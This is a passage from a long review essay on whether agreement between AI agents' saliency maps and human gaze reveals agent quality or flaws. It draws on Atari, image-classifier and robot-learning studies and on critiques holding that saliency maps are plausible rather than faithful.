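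Untrained networks had an average correlation of 0.17 with human gaze, apparently because they already respond to conspicuous features. Training raised this to 0.32. Attention was concentrated on the chicken in Freeway and on the paddle and ball in Breakout.

Agreement with human gaze also tracked the score. Guo and colleagues saved each network at ten points during training and correlated its agreement with its score. The correlation averaged 0.81 over five games. They left out Montezuma's Revenge because the agents never scored a point in it. As a control, they replaced the human gaze map with a map of whatever was moving, and the average fell to 0.40. With a map of conspicuous colours, edges and brightness, it was −0.26. Agreement with human gaze generally tracked the score better than agreement with these simpler maps did, though in Breakout the motion map did almost as well (0.64 against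 0.66).

Guo and colleagues then repeated the analysis with recorded fixations on frames from human play, which removes the gaze predictor's errors. The correlation with score, now using KL divergence, averaged 0.68 over the five games, compared with 0.79 for predicted gaze. They say their main conclusions still hold, which seems fair for four of the games, but in Frostbite the correlation was only 0.34. On a second measure, the share of fixated pixels that the agent gave above-average weight, Frostbite's correlation was −0.46. Neither Frostbite correlation differs reliably from zero.

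The agreement of 0.32 between agents and predicted human gaze is well below the agreement among agents. Guo and colleagues found that the maps of five agents that differed only in their seed had an average correlation of 0.92. This comparison exaggerates the gap between agents and people, because the agents' maps all come from the same method and network design and so share its quirks. The gaze predictor is also imperfect. On held-out human play, its maps had a correlation of 0.56 with the real ones, so an agent whose map matched a player's actual gaze exactly would have scored only about 0.56. The practical maximum was therefore not far above 0.56, and training raised the agents' agreement from 0.17 to 0.32.

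We can still infer from the 0.92 that the disagreement with people is systematic. Agents that learned separately came to rely on the same regions, many of which a person would not look at. Because these agents normally disagree with people, a reviewer can't treat disagreement alone as a warning sign. A change from an agent's usual level of disagreement might be informative, and Guo and colleagues looked for such changes in two kinds of frame.

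### Moments before a lost life, and unfamiliar screens

An agent can lose a life because it missed a danger, or because it noticed the danger and chose the wrong action. These failures need different fixes, but the game score doesn't show which one occurred. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life, leaving out Freeway, which the agents played almost perfectly. They diagnose bad perception if the agent's attention matches human gaze less than usual in these frames, and a bad policy if it matches more than usual.

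Agreement fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite. In one Montezuma frame, the agent's weight was on the bottom of a ladder, while the gaze predictor marked the player's character and an approaching enemy. But agreement rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. The Ms. Pac-Man agent put its weight on Pac-Man and the nearest ghost, as a person would, and then ran into the ghost. In a Seaquest frame, both maps marked the empty oxygen gauge, and the agent ran out of air anyway. In Breakout, the agent's map missed the ball in one frame and marked it in another where the agent could still have saved it. *CR-Eyes* (2026) similarly describes an Atari agent that picked out the player's character as relevant but still played badly.

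This diagnosis is useful, but its "bad policy" half has weaker evidence than the other half. When a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man, the two things that matter are side by side, and a person has little reason to look elsewhere. An agent that always puts weight on Pac-Man would match human gaze more closely than usual in these frames, even if its perception were no better. A map also can't show whether the network detected which way the ghost was moving. A fairer test would compare the fatal frames with equally dangerous ones that the agent survived.

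This result weakens the case for using low agreement to choose which frames to inspect. That rule would lead a reviewer to the failures in Montezuma's Revenge but away from them in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where agreement is higher than average just before a death. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025) summarizes the study as showing that agents fail more often when their attention diverges from human gaze, but this was true in only some of the games. A reviewer would have to know which pattern a game follows before interpreting low agreement.

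The check worked better on unfamiliar screens. Guo and colleagues used frames from late stages that human players had reached but the agents never had. Agreement dropped in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where these stages contain new objects. In Frostbite, people looked at a polar bear that appears late in the game, but the agents' maps mostly missed it. Agreement rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where the late stages contain the same objects, but more of them, moving faster. Guo and colleagues suspect that these frames resemble the dangerous ones described above.

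The choice of measure mattered in Breakout, where the correlation fell in late frames but the KL divergence hardly changed. This is probably because the agents still attended to the ball and paddle, which keeps the divergence low, but also attended to unfamiliar patterns of bricks, which lowers only the correlation.

A safety reviewer would want to know when an agent overlooks a new object, and here human gaze revealed this without anyone listing the new objects in advance. However, this test used frames from human play. For an agent working alone in an unfamiliar place, someone would have to rely on a gaze predictor, whose training data may not have included the new object either.

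### How far ahead the agent plans

The discount factor, γ, sets how heavily an agent weights later rewards. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its value. A reward 100 steps away keeps almost none of its value with γ at 0.9, 37 percent at the usual setting of 0.99, and 99 percent at 0.9999. Guo and colleagues trained agents with seven values from 0.1 to 0.9999.

Averaged over the games, agreement with human gaze was highest when γ was 0.9. In Breakout, agents trained with this value attended mainly to the ball. At 0.99 their attention was divided between the ball and the display of remaining lives, and at 0.9999 it moved to the display. A high γ also produced the Seaquest agent that watched its oxygen while an enemy approached. With γ at 0.9, the agent attended to the enemy and scored 15 percent higher than at 0.99. The same change raised the score in Ms. Pac-Man by 18 percent.

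One reading of the gaze result is that people are a little short-sighted in these games and that agents benefit from being so too. Guo and colleagues suggest instead that people also care about oxygen and lives but keep them in memory and only glance at them occasionally. An agent with no such memory has to read the gauge off the screen every time. If that's right, some of the disagreement at high discount factors comes from what gaze leaves out and isn't evidence of a fault in the agent. But the lower scores in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man suggest that a fault in the agent caused at least some of the disagreement.

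### Does agreement predict quality among finished agents?

The correlation of 0.81 between agreement and score is weaker evidence for using gaze as a test of quality than it may seem. Both numbers come from the same agents at successive stages of training, and both rise as training goes on. Height and vocabulary also rise together through childhood, but we wouldn't use an adult's height to judge their vocabulary. Agreement can even rise without any improvement in score, as it did during training on Montezuma's Revenge, where the score stayed at zero.

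To judge a finished agent by its agreement with human gaze, we need to know whether that agreement separates good finished agents from bad ones. Guo and colleagues come closest to answering this, using 24 ready-trained models per game from six other algorithms. These include DQN, which learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and two algorithms that evolve networks by random mutation and selection.

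| Game | Agreement and score during training | Agreement and score across 24 finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The average correlation of 0.63 is real evidence, and the simplest version of the objection doesn't apply because these models are not successive snapshots of one agent. Four of the five correlations are statistically significant if the 24 models are counted separately. But each algorithm contributed three to five models, and models from the same algorithm are probably near-copies in this respect, as the PPO agents were, so the number of independent data points may be closer to six. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and only the one for Ms. Pac-Man does.

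One version of the objection still holds. An algorithm that learns a game badly may leave its finished agent in much the same state as an early snapshot of a better one. Comparing finished agents from different algorithms would then partly repeat the comparison between early and late training. A cleaner test would be to compare agents with the same algorithm and the same amount of training, and check whether those that agree more with human gaze play better.

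The discount-factor experiment comes closer to that because it varies one setting of one algorithm, but its results are mixed. Averaged over the games, both score and agreement with human gaze peaked at a discount factor of 0.9. But in most individual games the default of 0.99 gave the best score, while agreement usually peaked at 0.9 or lower, and at 0.5 in Seaquest. Choosing agents by agreement would have avoided the very bad ones at 0.9999 but often missed the best.

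Larger comparisons of image classifiers are less encouraging. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 trained classifiers with maps of the regions that people had marked as important for recognizing an object. They expressed agreement as a percentage of the agreement between groups of people. It peaked at 38 percent and then declined as accuracy improved. The most accurate model classified 85.8 percent of images correctly but reached only 22 percent agreement, the same as a model with 63 percent accuracy. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same rise and fall across several hundred models. They suggest that the most accurate classifiers exploit background textures and other cues that people don't use.

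These studies used marked regions instead of gaze and tested photo recognition rather than game playing, but they suggest a way to reconcile the findings. Agreement with human attention may be a decent guide to quality while a system is still learning what people know, but a poor one once it approaches or passes human performance. Guo and colleagues' agents seem to belong to the earlier stage, since in every Atari game but Freeway the human players reached scores that the agents never did. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier comparison, found that the value of agreement also depends on the task. Networks whose attention was closer to people's were better at telling similar categories apart, but forcing networks to match human attention did little to improve action recognition.

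A network's design also affects its agreement score, which makes it harder to compare different kinds of network. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* compares four captioning models trained on the same data. Some wrote their captions with a transformer and others with an LSTM, an older design that keeps a running summary of the words so far. The LSTM models' agreement with human gaze was 81 to 89 percent of the agreement between two people, while the transformers' was 47 to 74 percent. Yet the LSTM maps spread their weight almost evenly over about 195 of the image's 196 patches, whereas people concentrated on roughly 18 to 26. The measure compared only how two maps ranked the patches, so a nearly flat map could still score well. The LSTM maps also changed less than people's gaze did when the task changed.

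In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of saliency method accounted for 35.9 percent of the variation in agreement with people, more than the network's architecture (25.3 percent) or the set of training images (1.5 percent). Guo and colleagues used one saliency method throughout, which avoids the largest of these sources of variation. They had to crop the score display out of the frames before comparing algorithms, because agents like DQN put weight on it. Cropping made the comparison fairer, but it also removed one of the clearest differences between those agents and people.

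### Checks that don't need an eye tracker

Later researchers kept the idea of an outside reference but looked for ones easier to get than gaze. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, used regions that people had already labelled in image datasets. One of its measures scores a model by the share of images in a dataset where the model's most salient pixel falls inside the labelled region.

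In a controlled test, the researchers added a coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. One model was trained with colours that always matched the digit, and the other with random colours. Both were over 98 percent accurate on pictures with matching colours, so both would have passed ordinary testing. But the most salient pixel lay on the digit in 4.8 percent of pictures for the first model and 69.9 percent for the second. When the researchers randomized the colours, the first model's accuracy fell to 46.1 percent. The coloured square is a confounder like the brake light, and comparing the models with a human reference exposed it without anyone having to guess what it was.

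A more natural example used photographs of faces. Bang and colleagues trained a model to detect smiles, using data in which people with black hair were usually smiling and people with blond hair usually weren't. It was 93.6 percent accurate on test data with the same bias, slightly better than a model trained on balanced data, but its most salient pixel was never on the mouth. The balanced model's most salient pixel was on the mouth 26.3 percent of the time, which would not be very reassuring by itself.

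A low score can be harmless. Bang and colleagues trained three models on the balanced data, and all were 92 to 93 percent accurate. One relied mainly on the mouth, another on the nose, and the third on both. The most salient pixel was in the mouth in 84 percent of images for the first model and 0.2 percent for the second. A reviewer who had labelled only mouths would have failed the second model, even though it was working normally. Across 195 classifiers of ordinary photographs, Bang and colleagues found accurate models with low alignment and inaccurate ones with high alignment. Alignment also didn't predict how well a model's features transferred to a new set of images. Alignment seems best at telling apart models that are otherwise alike, and someone still has to investigate why they differ.

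Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tracked agents' attention without a human map in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up an agent's saliency over each object on the screen, such as the ball or the bricks, and followed the totals throughout training. In Breakout, agents trained with four algorithms all began by shifting saliency from the bricks to the ball and paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. DQN and a variant called QR-DQN later shifted back towards the bricks, which ended up with about 60 percent of the total, compared with about 20 percent for PPO and a related algorithm, A2C. This difference could not be seen in the final scores, since QR-DQN did about as well as PPO and A2C, at around 400 points.

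Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks to test what the maps suggested. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points, while PPO and A2C agents played as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which had little weight in any of the maps, made no measurable difference. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change.

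In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned nothing, the agents' attention maps kept some weight on the useless ball. When the agents could reach only one ball, they sometimes went for the useless one. In another experiment, agents used a simulated arm to press buttons. Agents trained with buttons that never moved relied heavily on the arm's joint positions, while those trained with moving buttons put more weight on the sight of the buttons. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the agents trained with fixed buttons had overfitted to the joint positions, which were a reliable cue only while the buttons didn't move.

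The problem with the bricks would probably have lowered the correlation between the agent's attention and human gaze, because people playing Breakout look mostly at the ball and paddle. KL divergence penalizes extra attention less. If an agent's weight on the places people look falls from 80 to 40 percent, the KL divergence rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, which is half the average divergence between Guo and colleagues' gaze predictor and real gaze. Guo and colleagues chose KL because it tolerates extra attention. Such a measure is good at finding what an agent has missed but rather bad at finding causal confusion, because a confounder is typically something the agent relies on and the person ignores.

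Covert attention would be less of a problem if researchers could measure what a player uses instead of where the player looks. Krauss and Yairi tried to infer this from the actions in Atari-HEAD. One network learns a mask that keeps a small part of each frame and replaces the rest with material from another frame chosen at random. A second network predicts the player's action from the result, which trains the first to keep the parts that are useful for the prediction. They did this in six games, for human players and for agents that outscore people on average.

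Each mask's score is the amount of predicted human gaze it contained divided by the amount in a random mask of the same size. If a mask covers 5 percent of the frame and contains 15 percent of the gaze, the score is 3. The human masks averaged 3.75 and the agent masks 3.25, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). A plain blob in the centre of the screen scored 2.92, and the human masks didn't score reliably higher than that either. In Space Invaders, the agent masks scored higher than the human masks.

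If the features that predict a person's own actions match that person's gaze only slightly better than an agent's features do, a moderate mismatch with gaze is weak evidence that the agent is doing something a person wouldn't. Gaze and the predictive features probably differ partly because players don't look at things they already know. In the racing game Enduro, people looked far down the road, while the mask of features that predicted their actions also included their own car. The masks are imperfect too, because a feature can help predict an action even if the player didn't use it.

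Krauss and Yairi also trained new agents that saw only part of each frame. Agents given the mask from human actions, set to keep 16 percent of the features, did about as well as agents that saw everything (a relative score of 1.10 against 1.00). Agents given a mask of the same size made from predicted gaze scored 0.52. The gaze mask was cruder, since it could only remove features while the action mask could also dim them, but the gap was large and appeared in all six games. An agent that sees only what people look at misses much of what it needs to play well.

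## The case that an agent should look elsewhere than a person does

Agents restricted to human gaze probably played badly partly because gaze is how people cope with a small fovea and a limited memory. Chuang, Zou and colleagues' *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) cites an estimate that seeing the whole scene sharply would take a primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, about a thousand times larger. An Atari agent receives every pixel of the frame at once and at the same resolution. It doesn't have to choose where to look, so it isn't obvious why it should copy human gaze.

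### Looking instead of remembering

Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz studied this in the 1990s by having people copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* describes a screen with separate areas for the pattern, the spare blocks and the workspace. People kept looking back at the pattern, often twice for the same block, once before picking up a match and once before placing it. The first look probably supplied the colour and the second the position. In *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, Pelz points out that people could easily have memorized several blocks at a time. He concludes that they balance memory against eye movements according to the effort each takes, and that memory takes more.

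Ballard called this a "just-in-time" strategy, and it also appears in unfamiliar tasks. In *Just-in-time*, Keshava, Nosrat Nezami and colleagues (2024) had 55 people sort 16 objects on a life-size virtual shelf. The easy version required sorting by colour or shape, and the hard version by both. People took nearly twice as long to prepare each move in the hard version, 4.1 seconds compared with 2.1, but only slightly longer to make it. They spent most of the extra preparation time searching for the next object, and they seem to have avoided memorizing the shelf or planning far ahead.

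A gaze recording shows what a person still needed to find out at a given moment, but not what they already knew. Guo and colleagues suggest that the oxygen level in Seaquest is an example of something players already knew.

People can also look at a place before anything appears there. *Eye guidance in natural vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) reviews studies of people making tea, driving and playing ball games. Players look at the spot where a ball will bounce at least a tenth of a second before it arrives, when nothing distinguishes that spot from its surroundings. A perturbation map of an agent would probably show nothing there, since blurring a blank patch barely changes the image. The agent could be tracking the ball well, and its map could still fail to match the player's gaze at a moment when that gaze is most skilful.

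Some fixations serve no purpose. When people turn from one side of a room to the other, their eyes sometimes stop briefly on the way, at no particular object. People waiting for a kettle to boil look at all sorts of things. Tatler and colleagues think it is probably a mistake to assume that every fixation has an identifiable purpose. Fixations without a purpose are a problem for methods that train on every fixation.

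However, the same research found that people look almost exclusively at relevant objects during tasks like making a sandwich, whereas beforehand they look at relevant and irrelevant objects about equally. Different people also look at much the same things at much the same times. So gaze is better evidence of what matters than of what doesn't, which fits the collapse Pani and Yang saw when they made their gaze loss very strong.

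### Operators who watch the gripper

If gaze depends on what a person needs to find out, it should change with the equipment they use. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple task, picking up a fork or spoon and putting it in a cup or on a knife rest. Eight people did it in four ways: with their own hands, with a handheld robot gripper, with a robot arm they moved directly, and with a control arm whose movements a second robot arm copied. The second arm stood further away, moved with a slight delay and gave no sense of touch.

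The researchers measured how often a person's gaze was closer, on average, to the object or destination than to the hand or gripper. With the second arm, people watched the gripper more than they did when using their own hands. Ishida and colleagues suggest that operators can't feel where a remote gripper is, so they have to look. The robot already gets this information from sensors in its joints, so it doesn't have the difficulty that makes operators look at the gripper.

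Ishida and colleagues then trained robot policies to put the fork in the cup. All the policies learned from the same demonstrations, recorded with the second arm, but used gaze from different devices. For each device, a network learned to predict gaze and marked a gaze point on every training image. The researchers blended abstract patterns into the image away from that point to teach the policy to rely on the area around it. They tested picking up and placing separately, with 16 attempts at each.

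| Source of gaze | Pick | Place | Pick, with distractors | Place, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 7 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Own hands | 12 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Handheld gripper | 12 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Arm moved directly | 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Control arm and second arm | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Gaze from people using their own hands helped in every condition, especially with unfamiliar objects on the table. Gaze from people operating the second arm badly hurt performance, even though the demonstrations came from that same arm. This should worry anyone who records gaze from remote operators, the obvious way to collect it.

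But where people looked can't be the whole explanation. Gaze with the handheld gripper did not differ reliably from gaze with bare hands, yet the policy trained on it placed the fork correctly in only 5 of 16 attempts, compared with 16 of 16 for bare hands. Ishida and colleagues suggest that gaze spread over several things is also harder to predict, and a wrong prediction badly hurts performance when training obscures everything else. In Zhou and colleagues' study, operators also controlled a robot remotely, but the crosshair left the rest of the image intact, and success roughly doubled.

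A simple fix is to tell people where to look. When Ishida and colleagues asked participants to watch the objects, participants looked at them more with every device. But in a companion experiment with virtual-reality headsets, participants also rated the task as more demanding when given this instruction. Gaze training is attractive because people produce gaze data without extra effort, which is no longer true when they have to control their gaze deliberately.

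### Experts and the unexpected

Experts look efficiently because they know what they are looking for, but that focus can make them miss other things. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. In the last case they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

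Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They regard this as a sign of expertise because the analysts were filtering out something irrelevant to the match. That seems reasonable when the object is irrelevant, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, describes radiology experiments in which the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass.

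An agent trained on gaze from the lung experiment might inherit less of the radiologists' error from that gaze than one would expect. Most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla looked at it, so their gaze maps would have marked it, and training on those maps would push the agent's attention towards it. The agent would learn the omission from the radiologists' reports, which an imitator copies whether or not it uses gaze. The experiment is better evidence against the idea that gaze shows what an expert relied on, since these experts looked at the gorilla and made no use of it.

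The places experts never look are a bigger concern. A radiologist searching for lung nodules has little reason to examine the breast tissue at the edge of the scan. Gaze losses like the coverage loss reduce attention to unviewed regions, so an agent could learn to ignore that tissue even though it receives every pixel of it. People are partly protected because sudden movements and unusual objects can draw their eyes away from a task. Tatler and colleagues call some such surprise mechanism essential. An agent can learn it from gaze only if the recordings contain surprises, and ordinary demonstrations contain few, so the agent would mostly learn the expert's routine.

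In Guo and colleagues' Frostbite result, by contrast, people looked at the unfamiliar polar bear and the agents' maps mostly missed it. The tasks may explain the difference, since a player has to watch for anything that might be dangerous, while the radiologists were searching for one kind of object. Leaving out gaze would not guarantee that an agent notices the unexpected either, because a network trained only to detect nodules has not learned to report a gorilla.

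### Did better classifiers become less human?

If human attention mostly reflects human limits, we might expect networks to move away from it as they improve. Image classifiers did this for some years. Fel and colleagues found that agreement with human attention rose and then fell across 84 classifiers. They based this on maps from an online game called ClickMe, in which a person marks the parts of a photograph that matter and a network tries to recognize the object from those parts alone.

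Even the highest agreement was low. Half of the classifiers matched people's maps no better than a single average map used for every photograph. Fel and colleagues also tested how people and networks use the marked features. They showed 199 people pictures in which only some of these features were visible and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. The more accurate classifiers again tended to be less like people. Among the ordinary classifiers, the closest match to people had only 63 percent accuracy on the standard test.

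Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared networks with recordings from monkeys' brains. As networks became more accurate at recognizing objects, they got better at predicting the activity of neurons involved in that task, but beyond about 70 percent accuracy they got worse. A 2023 network that outperformed people at recognizing objects predicted the neurons no better than a small one from 2019. The researchers consider this bad news for the study of vision, but add that the networks' unfamiliar strategies may be very valuable for work such as biomedical image analysis. That would be a good reason to let an agent look at different parts of an image than a radiologist does.

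But the classifiers' history doesn't show that accuracy requires unfamiliar strategies. Fel and colleagues trained a vision transformer with an added penalty for differing from the ClickMe maps, a method they call the neural harmonizer. Its agreement with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent, and its accuracy rose by 4 percent. They also acknowledge that the test's labels contain errors, so some of recent networks' accuracy may come from shortcuts in the dataset, such as the watermarks in Linsley and colleagues' examples. Rewarding such shortcuts may partly explain why ordinary training stopped making classifiers more human-like.

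Later work still found the gap, though it varies. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and heavier use of altered training images all reduced agreement with human perception. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people's mistakes on distorted images were more like other people's than like almost any model's. Results for vision-language models, which take both images and text, are mixed. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Molmo 7B-D matched human gaze about as well as the best of the small captioning models trained for the study, but Qwen3.5 9B did much worse.

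Training can still reduce the gap. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) tuned a vision transformer on human fixations, which brought its attention closer to human gaze on all five measures. A control model trained on the same fixations paired with the wrong images matched human gaze less well, so the tuned model had learned something about individual images as well as where people look in general. As of 2026, greater accuracy doesn't reliably make a model's attention more human-like, but a model can have both.

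### Agents with human-like eyes

If gaze is a solution to narrow vision, it should suit an agent whose vision is narrow. Some of the difference between people and networks seems to come from what their sensors deliver. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) shows that blurring the test images makes classifiers' mistakes more like people's. The most effective blur removes roughly the detail that human vision loses when an image appears only briefly.

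*EVA* (2026) tests a classifier that looks at an image through a series of small glimpses. The study found that when the network gets more information from each glimpse, it has less need to look around and its sequence of glimpses becomes less human-like, which the paper calls an "alignment tax". The functional account predicts this, because an agent that sees more at a time has less use for human eye movements.

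A robot may have a practical reason to accept narrow vision, because processing a whole image in detail takes a lot of computation. The system in *Look, Focus, Act* imitates the fovea by changing how a vision transformer divides the camera image. The usual method divides it into equal patches, here in an 18 by 18 grid, which gives 324 tokens. The foveated version uses small patches around a predicted gaze point and larger ones in rings further out, then shrinks them all to the same size. This covers a similar area with 20 tokens.

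Since every token can draw on every other, cutting 324 tokens to 20 reduces the number of pairs from about 105,000 to 400. Total computation in the part that processes images falls by less, 94 percent, because much of a transformer's work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. A training step for the whole policy took 124 milliseconds instead of 833.

The gaze data came from an operator who wore a headset with an eye tracker while controlling a two-armed robot. Chuang and colleagues tried predicting gaze with a separate network and as an extra output of the policy, alongside the movements. They also trained a coarse policy with 20 equal patches to separate the effect of foveation from the effect of having fewer tokens. The table shows success rates averaged over six simulated tasks, for policies whose vision networks were pretrained on other images.

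| Policy | Tokens | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine grid | 324 | 69.5% | 45.3% |
| Coarse grid | 20 | 66.3% | 36.0% |
| Foveated, separate gaze network | 20 | 73.8% | 50.5% |
| Foveated, gaze predicted with movements | 20 | 62.7% | 50.2% |

With only 20 tokens, putting the detail where a person would look clearly helped. The foveated policy with a separate gaze network also did slightly better than the fine grid, with a small fraction of the computation. Chuang and colleagues conclude that foveation makes policies more robust to distractors, but these averages support that only in part. Distractors lowered success by 24 points for the fine grid and by 23 for the foveated policy with a separate gaze network, so that policy kept its lead but was not noticeably more robust. The version that predicted gaze along with movements lost only 12 points, but its success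 rate was lower to begin with.

On a physical robot the differences were small. With distractors, the foveated policy dropped a ball through a hoop in 56 percent of attempts, compared with 48 percent for the fine grid, but was slightly worse at inserting a toothbrush into a hole (14 percent compared with 18). With 50 attempts each, these gaps could easily be due to chance. The experiments also included no policy that placed the fovea by other means, such as an object detector, so they are better evidence for foveation than for human gaze in particular.

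An agent with a fovea also shares a human problem, because it needs enough peripheral vision to work out where to look next. In one simulated task, the robot had to hang a package on a small hook that started at the edge of its view, where the patches are coarse. The policy that predicted gaze along with movements had trouble finding the hook and succeeded 30 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the fine grid.

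*CR-Eyes* tested whether human-like limits would produce human-like gaze without training on gaze data. Its Atari agent sees one cell of a 5 by 5 grid at a time and remembers only the last four views. At every step it chooses both a game action and a place to look. It can pause the game, as the players in Atari-HEAD could, but it loses points for pausing and for large eye movements. It learned by trial and error in three games, and human gaze was used mainly for comparison.

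Early in a game of Seaquest, the agent's map of where it looked was close to the human one, but it looked at things in a different order. A heatmap adds up looks over time, so two players can have similar maps even if one looks at everything too late. In one scene from Asterix, the agent looked at an empty area on the right while its character was in the top left corner. People mostly paused when the situation was complicated, whereas the agent tended to pause just before it lost.

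This is only weak evidence that human-like limits fail to produce human-like gaze. The agent's limits were stricter than a person's, because it saw nothing outside its current cell, while people see the rest of the screen in less detail and use it to decide where to look next. The agent also played poorly. With pausing, it scored 68 points in Seaquest, compared with 156 for non-expert people at normal speed and 64,710 for the Atari-HEAD players. An agent that hasn't learned what is about to happen in a game can't look in advance at where it will happen, whatever the limits on its vision.

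## The case that a matching map only looks like an explanation

The agent in *CR-Eyes* sees one cell of the screen at a time, so researchers can have little doubt about where it looked. Most agents take in the whole image at once, and researchers must infer from a saliency map which parts the agent relies on. Critics of these maps argue that this inference often fails. If they are right, a map that matches human gaze could reassure people about an agent that relies on something else.

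### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausible explanations, which convince people, with faithful ones, which accurately show how the model reached its decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will be confident but wrong about how the program reached its prediction, which Jacovi and Goldberg suggest may be the worst case.

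They conclude that human judgement can't measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need an explanation. They also rule out comparing explanations with correct answers supplied by people, because this rewards an explanation for showing what the model ought to use. A human gaze map is an answer of this kind. The players who produced it knew nothing about the agent, so agreement with their gaze shows that a saliency map is plausible, meaning that it looks right. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) makes the same criticism of an earlier study that compared saliency maps with the pieces chess experts had marked as important.

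This argument rules out using gaze to judge a map, but not to judge an agent once other evidence has shown that the map is faithful. A high agreement score alone has at least two possible causes. The agent may rely on what people look at, or the map may highlight those objects regardless of what the agent relies on.

The distinction matters more when plausibility becomes a goal. In their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue against pursuing plausibility and call the matter an ethical issue. Pani and Yang list increased trust as a benefit of their gaze training, because the resulting attention maps mirror human strategies, but that trust is a benefit only if the maps are faithful.

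### What researchers read into maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers in a pool of 90. All 46 treated the salient regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with any further experiment. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, or that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target.

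Atrey and colleagues propose writing each claim as a chain: an object is salient, so the agent has learned to represent something, which leads to some behaviour. An experimenter can then change the object in the game and check whether the map and the behaviour respond as the claim predicts. Blurring the pixels isn't enough, because a blurred patch doesn't correspond to any state of the game. So they used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can move a brick or an enemy and the game draws the new frame. They tested three claims on agents that played Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man.

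The first was the popular idea that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. In one frame, the saliency map was bright at the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel when it was shifted sideways. But the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, also changed the pattern. The saliency depended on the tunnel's position, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

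The second claim was about Amidar, where the score display was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, mostly because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course each time. For maps that mask whole objects, the change in reward correlated only weakly with the change in saliency, at between 0.04 and 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, although three of the four are significant in its own table.

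The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. With object maps, Atrey and colleagues found almost no relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. With perturbation maps, the kind that Guo and colleagues used, closer enemies were somewhat more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the relation disappeared for four of the five and was weak for the other (−0.13). Something else that varied with distance during play had probably produced most of the original relation.

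These results are stronger evidence against what people infer from saliency maps than against the maps themselves. In Amidar, the map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score hurt the agent's play, but it couldn't show how the agent used the score. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for generating hypotheses but not for confirming them.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

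In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the maps by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its map of a bird photograph should look quite different from the trained network's map.

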